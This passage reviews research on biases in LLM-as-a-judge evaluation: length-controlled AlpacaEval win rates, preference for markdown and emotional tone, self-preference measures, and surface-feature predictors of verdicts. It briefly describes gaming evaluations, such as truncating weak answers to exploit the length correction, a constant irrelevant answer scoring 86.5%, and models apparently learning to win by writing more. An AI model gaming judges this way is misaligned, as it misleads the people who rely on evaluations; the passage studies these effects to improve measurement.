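- The length term starts from the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation so that 1 stands for a typical difference. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, because the tenth extra paragraph should count for less than the first. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this pair of models follow length.
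- The instruction term allows for the fact that some tasks suit the baseline better than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how far that difficulty affects the comparison.

For two answers of equal length, the length term is zero. Leaving it out and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

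Suppose that, for one instruction, the model term is −0.3 and the instruction term is +0.1, so the tested model is slightly weaker overall. Suppose also that $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term is about 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.41, and applying $\sigma$ gives a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the model is the favourite only because its answer is longer. At two standard deviations, $\tanh$ rises to just 0.96 and the chance of winning to 64%, so doubling the extra length adds only four points.

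The formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all models together, and then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged.

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting short every answer on which the model does badly. The losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and the correction would restore the lost wins. To prevent this, a weak penalty on large values of the length coefficient $\phi$ makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first.

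With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The rankings also moved closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a promising but uncertain gain (p = 0.07). Models with short answers climbed, including an older version of GPT-4 that gained 20 places. The models that fell the most were open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had learned to win by writing more.

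Hu and colleagues think the correction removes too much. They asked people to compare GPT-4's answers under three different prompts with its ordinary answers, and compared the results with the judge's.

| GPT-4's answers | Win rate with people (%) | Judge's raw win rate (%) | Judge's length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
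| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

In every row, the raw win rate is closer to the human win rate than the corrected one is. In the last row, the correction turns a clear win into a draw. If the extra length carries extra information, setting the length term to zero also removes the credit for that information.

The two findings are compatible because a rank correlation over 38 models depends only on their order, so it can improve even as the individual percentages move further from human preferences. The length-controlled rate also estimates what the preference would be if the answers were equally long, while the people in the table judged the actual answers. It makes sense for ranking models when some may have lengthened their answers to win, but it is a poor estimate of how much people like a particular set of detailed answers.

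Hu and colleagues propose matching answers by length before comparing them. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference from the same band. With this method, the judge's win rates came within about one point of those from human judgments for all three prompts. The method requires a new set of reference answers, but it doesn't assume anything about how length and content combine.

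*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, so controlling for one feature does not protect a judge from manipulation.

### Formatting and tone

Two answers of the same length can differ in how they look and sound. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that the judges of the time favored style over factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

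Soumik measured formatting separately from other aspects of style by giving judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the scale from −1 to 1, averaged over both orders, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o again came closest to neutral, at +0.10.

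Headings and lists can make a text easier to read, so a judge might be right to reward them. To check this, two people compared 30 of the pairs. On average they preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 40 points.

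Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. Combining reasoning with scores on five criteria and judging each pair in both orders had raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, but it left Claude's preference for markdown just as strong, at 0.73.

Tone produced the largest effects in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. For 150 of the maths and science questions, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and was told to keep its content, length and conclusion. An angry version of a sum about two cars is still correct but includes the phrase "for crying out loud" when giving the total.

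When the better answer had the emotional tone, the median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell most, from 94% to 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell least, from 97% to 42%. Cheerfulness had the least effect: the median judge kept 56% of its verdicts, compared with 20% for anger. Adding a tone to the worse answer changed almost nothing, because the judges had nearly always rejected that answer already.

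Newer judges are no better at this than older ones. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 38%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge in the comparison, fell the least, from 87% to 71%.

Typed decision models did almost as badly, with a median fall from 99% to 42%. Their probabilities give little warning, because an emotional tone reversed confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones. Most other changes to the prompt mainly affected uncertain verdicts, reversing 30% of those given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9.

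Invented citations had a similar effect. Lukassen and colleagues added a made-up book, web address or quotation to one of two answers from the public preference datasets. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 67% to 31% when the citation was on the better answer, and rose to 89% when it was on the worse one. The rise doesn't reflect better judgment, because the judges tended to choose the answer without the citation. Of the seven language-model judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations. Some of the invented sources were implausible, so penalizing them may have been sensible, and only a test with real citations could settle that.

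The results on tone need similar caution. The two answers to each question differed in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful rewrite affects both. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others flipped almost none, and the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in flips among the language-model judges. Either those pairs are hard for any model, or the rewrites changed more than the tone. We would need human verdicts on the same pairs to tell which. A second judge is also likely to flip on the same answers as the first, which limits what it can add.

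## Measuring a judge's preference for its own writing

Self-preference is the hardest of the three effects to isolate. Researchers can swap the order of two answers or pad one of them, but they can't change who wrote a text without changing the text. Most therefore keep the answer fixed and vary something else, such as the judge, the rival answer or the label naming the author.

### Why a good writer looks biased

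The obvious measure of self-preference is how often a judge ranks its own answer above another model's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) calculated this for eight models. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 was the most biased judge, placing its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, and Qwen3.8-27B was the least biased, at 18.8%.

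But the other seven judges also placed Opus's answers above about 85.5% of the rivals'. If Opus had agreed with them exactly, it would have scored 85.5% with no self-preference at all. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare how different judges rank the same answer. If $r_{kj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to the answer of model $j$, and there are $J$ judges, the rank bias of judge $j$ on one question is

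$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

A positive value means that the judge ranks its own answer closer to first place than the other judges do. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. In a list of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of the seven rivals, or about 14 percentage points. The third column below uses this conversion.

| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer (%) | Same share according to the other judges (%) | Rank bias (places) |
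|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7 | 62.0 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 47.5 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7 | 56.0 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8 | 47.1 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2 | 19.8 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8 | 14.2 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favour their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, but Opus drops to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first because it ranked its own answers near the top when the other judges found them about average. (The figures are slightly too high. Each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes everyone else's down. If all eight were equally biased, this would account for about an eighth of the 1.22.)

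The measured preference also depends on whether ranks or scores are used. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above nearly all the other answers. If a judge gives low scores in general, its raw scores can hide a preference for its own writing.

The other judges are also competitors, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished their check with physicians. A rank bias of 2.94 shows that Sol ranks its own answers differently than the other judges do, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

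### Tasks with a right answer

An answer key settles who is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, in both orders. On the pairs where exactly one answer is correct, self-preference splits into two parts:

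- The *legitimate* share is taken over all the pairs in which the judge picks its own answer. It is the proportion in which that answer is correct.
- The *harmful* rate is taken over the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. It is the proportion in which the judge still picks its own.

On the maths problems, the largest Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of 96.57% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the first is a percentage of the judge's choices in its own favour, while the second is a percentage of the pairs in which its own answer is wrong. Suppose the judge's answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks it every time. In the other 40 pairs its answer is wrong, and the judge picks it 34 times. Then 960 of its 994 choices in its own favour are legitimate, or 96.6%, but its harmful rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%.

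Both figures tended to be higher for more capable models. These models made fewer mistakes, so more of their self-preference was legitimate, but when they did write a wrong answer, they were more likely to prefer it. This second problem would hardly affect a leaderboard on which the judge is usually right. It matters more when someone uses the judge to find its own errors.

### Outside labels and pairs of equal quality

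Most judges work on open-ended answers, which have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaces the key with a majority vote of three models that neither wrote nor judged the answers under test. It measures a judge's bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks the judge's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this study and three others.

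Roytburg and colleagues break this kind of difference down further. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let $h$ be how often the judge picks its own answer when it deserves to lose, and $l$ how often it does so when it deserves to win. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,h - A\,(1-l).$$

Suppose a judge's own answer deserves to win 60 of 100 pairs and the judge picks it in 70. The bias is 10 points, but the judge may have picked its own answer in 20 pairs where it should have lost and rejected it in 10 where it should have won. A small bias can therefore hide a larger number of undeserved wins, which is why they concentrate on $h$, the harmful rate.

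Comparing a model's scores with those of outside judges doesn't always show self-preference. In a study by Zarei and colleagues, one model, GPT-OSS-120B, both wrote and judged summaries. It scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' estimate, and below that estimate in three of four conditions. The test could have missed a small effect, since only one model did both jobs and the summaries were closely matched.

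Another approach compares only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult selection of answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs.

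Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones. Yang and colleagues count a choice only if the model makes it in both orders, and subtract a baseline from pairs that other models wrote:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}.$$

$\rho_{\text{own}}$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For pairs of two outside answers, one of which is designated the target, $\rho_{\text{others}}$ is the share in which the judge picks the target both times.

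LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero.

The baseline corrects for unstable verdicts but does not remove general preferences for style, which Yang and colleagues want it to remove along with the position effect. Either answer in an outside pair can be the target, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps the same winner after a swap. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them will therefore get a positive $\beta$ from the lists alone, and $\beta$ will be negative for a judge that writes in a style it marks down.

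A score near zero can also mislead. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but its baseline was 0.007, which means it kept the same winner on only about 1.4% of the outside pairs when the order was swapped. Order decided almost all of its verdicts, so the score could hardly show any self-preference.

### Somebody else's mistake

Chen and colleagues' harmful rate has a different weakness. Suppose a judge has calculated the bookstore total as 295 dollars and must compare its answer with the correct one, 280. It will probably pick 295, but it would probably have done so whoever had written that answer. The harmful rate counts this choice as self-preference, although the judge may simply be unable to do the sum.

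Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct rival stays the same. If $s(a,b)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $a$ over $b$, the self-preference on that question is

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer},\ \text{rival}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer},\ \text{rival}).$$

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only about 20 of the 54 points depend on who wrote the answer. Even this difference is based on just 20 questions, because the model made so few mistakes.

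Across 37,448 comparisons from the four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this check, and about half of the individual tests lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in the larger models. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on the knowledge questions, while Llama 3.2 3B was 13 points less likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's.

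The substitute answers might have been more obviously wrong than the judge's own, which would inflate the difference. Roytburg and colleagues also used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar though noisier results. The check could also remove too much. If a judge favours other models from its family as well as itself, a substitute from that family will share some of the advantage, and the subtraction will cancel that part.

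The check also weakens the evidence for a popular remedy, which is to have the judge reason before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that this lowers the harmful rate. With the substitution, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first. Reasoning may mostly help a judge notice errors in general.

### Grading against a checklist

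Developers sometimes give a judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, hoping for more objective verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this prevents self-preference. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers on IFEval, whose criteria are simple instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a given test. A computer can check both kinds of criteria, so the true verdicts are known.

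The overestimation rate $O(J,G)$ is the share of criteria that the answers of model $G$ fail but judge $J$ marks as passed. Pombal and colleagues divide the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models:

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 failed 337 of the programming tests and, as a judge, marked 128 (38%) of those failures as passes. It marked an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures as passes, so its ratio was about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8. On the simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1.

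The ratio depends on how often a judge passes other models' failures as well as its own. Llama 4 Scout passed 79% of its own failures, about twice GPT-5's share, but it also passed 68% of other models' failures, so its ratio is only 1.17. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code in the study, and its ratio is so high partly because it made so few errors when judging other models.

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. When they compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, on tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. A model that misread the problem while writing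 its program may well misread it again while checking the program. In that case, it is repeating an error rather than favouring its own work.

On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, the ratios ran from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. After allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of five judges did. A difference of that size could change the order of models near the top of a leaderboard.

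### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. On this account, the judge recognises its own writing and rewards it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it.

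They measured familiarity with perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely continuations each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking tokens it considered likely.

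Pombal and colleagues recalculated their ratio for answers of different lengths, for answers of similar perplexity, and for answers the judge did or did not identify as its own. The length figures cover all twelve judges, while the other figures cover only the nine with public weights.

| Answers compared | Simple instructions | Programming tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
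| Judge's longest quarter | 1.02 | 5.32 | 1.10 |
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Judge says it wrote the answer | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Judge says it did not | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among equally familiar answers. On the programming tests it was 1.48, so something else contributes. On the other two tasks, the judges showed little self-preference to explain. The quarters with higher perplexity contain too few of the judges' own answers to be useful.

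The last two rows are evidence for recognition, most clearly for code. But agreeing with an answer may lead a judge to say that it wrote it, in which case the preference would cause the claim of authorship. The longest programs also had far higher ratios than the shortest, possibly because errors in long programs are harder to find.

GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient towards the code of its relative GPT-5 than towards its own, with ratios of 9.0 and 6.0. Recognition of its own text can't explain that, although a shared style or shared blind spots could. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiments behind the recognition account and found no self-preference after applying their check. GPT-4 was about 20 points more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than its own.

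Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely told the selections apart. At least 81% of those two judges' ratings on every criterion fell on two neighbouring scores.

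They count this as evidence against familiarity, since each model made characteristic choices that should have seemed familiar to it. The evidence is fairly weak, because all the selections drew on the same sentences, so familiar *wording* could not affect the result.

In their second experiment, judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the selection to another language model, whether or not the label was true. So a belief about authorship can change a score, but this doesn't establish that judges form such a belief unprompted or that a model's name has the same effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models that had written the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Some judges may not recognize their own product name as referring to them.

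A mixture of causes explains the results better than either account alone. Shared errors explain much of the rate of harmful self-preference on tasks with right answers. Some large models show further self-preference that neither recognition nor familiarity fully explains.

### Is authorship a simple feature?

A program can read an answer's position and length directly, but the text doesn't state who wrote it. A reward model receives only a question and an answer, so to reproduce a judge's preference for its own writing, it would need something like a style detector. This is an inference from how the effects work. None of these studies tested it by training a model to copy a judge's verdicts, but some of their results are relevant.

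A detector for the judge's own answers may be quite easy to learn. Chae and colleagues tried to identify which of the ten models had made a selection by looking at the five most similar selections. This basic method was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, without using any wording. Full answers contain many more clues, and a model trained to copy the judge's verdicts only has to separate the judge's answers from the rest.

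A model trained to copy a judge's verdicts may reproduce some of the judge's self-preference without detecting authorship. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they controlled for which model wrote it. If the judge's own answers are long and have many headings, a copy that rewards length and headings will favour them, along with similar answers from any other model.

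A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to copy when it comes from shared errors than when it comes from style. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers because it misunderstands the problems, their style won't reveal which ones it will prefer. A model trained to copy its verdicts would have to make the same mistakes or memorise them.

If the prompts name the author of each answer, authorship becomes as simple a cue as the order of the answers, and a fine-tuned judge can learn to favour one name directly. Developers can delete the names from the training data, but Ansari and colleagues' judges were about as biased without names as with them, so a copy could still learn most of the bias from the answers themselves.

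## Predicting verdicts from surface features alone

To estimate how much of a judge's everyday behaviour surface features reproduce together, researchers fit a surface-only model and count how often it predicts the judge's verdict. This simple predictor uses a few measurements of the two answers but never their text. Tests that swap the answers, pad one of them or change the author's name don't provide this estimate, because each changes only one thing about a comparison. If the surface-only model predicts well, a model trained to copy the judge can easily look accurate by relying on the same features.

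### The procedure

1. Put each pair in random order and collect the judge's verdicts. Send every prompt a second time to see how often the judge agrees with itself.
2. Choose the features in advance, such as the number of words, headings and list items. For each pair, subtract the second answer's values from the first's.
3. Split the questions into a training part and a test part, keeping all pairs on the same question together.
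4. Fit a logistic regression to the training verdicts.
5. Count how many test verdicts it predicts correctly, and compare the result with chance and with the judge's self-agreement.

The regression has the form

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,(x_k - x'_k)\Big),$$

where $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the values of feature $k$ for the first and the second answer, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weight $w_k$ shows how strongly the verdicts follow that feature when the others are equal. If the two answers have the same values throughout, only $b$ remains, so $b$ captures a preference for one slot.

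Step 3 matters because the same answer often appears in many pairs. If an answer has already won six comparisons, a predictor with thousands of features can memorise it and predict that it will win the seventh, but this would fail on a new question.

Suppose the judge's verdicts are evenly split, so chance is 50%. The judge repeats 96% of its verdicts, and the surface-only model predicts 72% of them. The share of the predictable part that the features recover is then

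$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.96 - 0.50} = \frac{0.22}{0.46} \approx 0.48.$$

Self-agreement can slightly understate the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. If the judge gives its usual verdict 98% of the time on every pair, two runs agree on about 96% of pairs, but a predictor that always named the usual verdict would be right 98% of the time. If the judge instead picks either verdict with equal probability on 8% of the pairs and always gives the same verdict on the rest, the ceiling is exactly 96%. The features therefore recover between 46% and 48%, a difference that rarely matters.

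In PayPal's case, the one-line rule matches the judge's verdicts 73.5% of the time, and the trained copies match them 83 to 85% of the time. If the copies' agreement is taken as the upper limit, the rule achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over chance.

### Words and word classes in mathematics answers

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict judges' verdicts on mathematics, where the correct answers are known. Eight open models answered school word problems, multiple-choice questions and competition problems. The same models then judged pairs of answers in both orders, deciding whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither.

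The predictors used two sets of features. One set, called TF-IDF, gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the answer and falls with the number of other answers that contain it. The other labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of 5 to 13 labels. Stephan and colleagues joined the features of the two answers and fitted a logistic regression for each of four larger judges.

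| Judge | Share of verdicts that are "both correct" (%) | Predicted from parts of speech (%) | Predicted from words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55 | 70 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50 | 72 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53 | 70 | 72 |

A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, came within three points of these figures. Roughly 25 to 30% of the verdicts remained unpredicted.

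A predictor that always answered "both correct" would be right about half the time, so the baseline is about 50% rather than the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the four possible verdicts. The judges' self-agreement is unknown, so the ceiling is set at 100%. Predicting from the words recovers 42 to 50% of the gap between baseline and ceiling, which is close to the result in the invented example.

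The results don't establish Stephan and colleagues' conclusion that the judges decide largely independently of the reasoning in the answers, because both sets of features capture more than style. Words reveal a problem's topic, and therefore its difficulty. The school problems are easy enough that two answers are often both right, and the four judges recognised such pairs more than 95% of the time. The competition problems are much harder and use a different vocabulary. A predictor that can tell the two sources apart will therefore correctly predict many "both correct" verdicts without any information about how the judge works.

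Word choice and sentence structure can also reveal which model wrote an answer, which helps predict the verdict because stronger models are right more often. The judges seem to use similar cues. When Qwen 2.5 14B solved a competition problem and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B did not, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 94.6% of the time. When Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama 3.1 70B itself was wrong, Llama judged correctly in only 14.5% of 62 cases. Self-preference or a shared error may explain some of that gap, but the pattern also held for pairs of other models.

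Memorization could also add a few points to the predictor's score. Each question produced 36 pairs, each judged in two orders, and the data was split into training and test sets by judgment rather than by question. The test set could therefore include answers that also appeared in training.

### Labels that length can predict

An even simpler predictor uses one feature and needs no fitting. AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, compares several judges with human preferences on about 650 instructions, each with four human verdicts. One of these judges is a rule that always picks the longer answer. The table below gives each judge's agreement with the majority of three people, and the rank correlation between the model ranking it produces and the human one.

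| Evaluator | Agreement with the human majority (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2 | 0.97 |
| A single human | 65.7 | 1.00 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3 | 0.72 |

Counting words came within 3.5 points of a single human and beat ChatGPT. Yet it ranked the models poorly, while ChatGPT ranked them fairly well. (The correlations rest on only nine models, so they are rough.)

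A single human and the longest-answer rule make different kinds of errors, a difference that agreement on single pairs can hide completely. The documentation measures how often an evaluator's single verdict departs from its own usual verdict, and how often its usual verdict departs from the human one. A single human has rates of 34.3% and, by definition, zero, while the longest-answer rule has rates of zero and 37.8%. People's disagreements are scattered, so they largely cancel out over hundreds of instructions. The rule makes the same error every time a model is wordy, so it ends up ranking models by wordiness.

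The 62.2% also reflects the human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, generalized this into the surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human label from the answers' lengths alone, tested on pairs it was not fitted to. They calculated the score for eight benchmarks and compared it with the average accuracy of 50 open judges, with each judge's accuracy averaged over both answer orders.

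| Benchmark | Surface-confound score (%) | Average judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80 | 46 |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77 | 82 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 70 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 62 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 55 |
| PKU safety preferences | 51 | 61 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 49 | 58 |

On RewardBench 2, a classifier that uses only length beats the average judge by 28 points. It would still be a poor judge, because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and drops to near chance on JudgeBench.

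The score measures how well the classifier predicts the labels, so it doesn't show what a judge does. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, for example, the better answers are mostly the shorter ones, and the classifier learned that pattern. The judges were right less than half the time, so they evidently weren't following the same rule. To find out how much length alone can reproduce of a judge's behaviour, the classifier has to predict the judge's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram instead intended the score to indicate when it is worth reading a judge's internal activations rather than its verdict.

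Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, extended the test from length to surface form in general. A fixed family of predictors, given both answers as a judge would be, reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. They trace the problem to labels assigned according to how an item was made. If good answers come from one process and bad answers from another, the two groups will usually differ in surface form, and a predictor can learn that difference.

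Developers can make the problem worse by correcting for length carelessly. RewardBench required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the length cue, making the shorter answer the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that favours shorter answers benefits from this, regardless of how well it assesses quality. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge, or a model trained to copy one, assesses content.

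### Predicting a verdict without the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts without access to the answers being judged. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with yes-or-no criteria that clinicians wrote for each case. A small Qwen model judged whether other models' answers met each criterion. The classifier received only the text of the criterion.

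Always guessing the most common verdict would be right 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on failures, is therefore a more useful measure, because any constant guess scores 50%. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88% without seeing any of the answers.

Much of this predictability may be harmless. A criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires only general advice. Even a fair judge would fail more answers on the first, and a classifier could learn this from the wording. The criteria that answers failed were longer on average and contained more negations.

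Bagaria and colleagues tested this explanation by having a model write two answers for the same criterion, one to meet it and one to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 cases, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Difficulty can't explain this result, since the criterion was the same for both answers. However, the model that wrote the answers was small, and some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The judge was also small, so the result is weak evidence about frontier judges.

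### Rules that people can read

Regression weights are much harder to interpret for thousands of part-of-speech sequences than for word count, so several methods summarise a set of verdicts as short rules in plain language.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as compression. They look for at most $n$ principles $c$ that let a language model reproduce as many of the original preferences as possible:

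$$\arg\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ are the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows the principles. A language model proposes principles to explain the preference in each pair. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model vote on the pairs according to each one kept. It then discards the principles that don't help and returns the best ones.

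To test whether the principles carry information, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human preferences in AlpacaEval's data. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels on 324 test pairs with its usual prompt, and 61% when given principles extracted from another 324 pairs. The principles made little difference on the original labels, because GPT-4o already matched most of those labels without them.

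They also tested individual principles that might point to a bias. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the preferences to which it applied in Chatbot Arena, and 57.7% in PRISM, a set of ratings from 1,396 people around the world. A preference for numbered lists matched 62 to 73% across three datasets, but it applied to fewer pairs.

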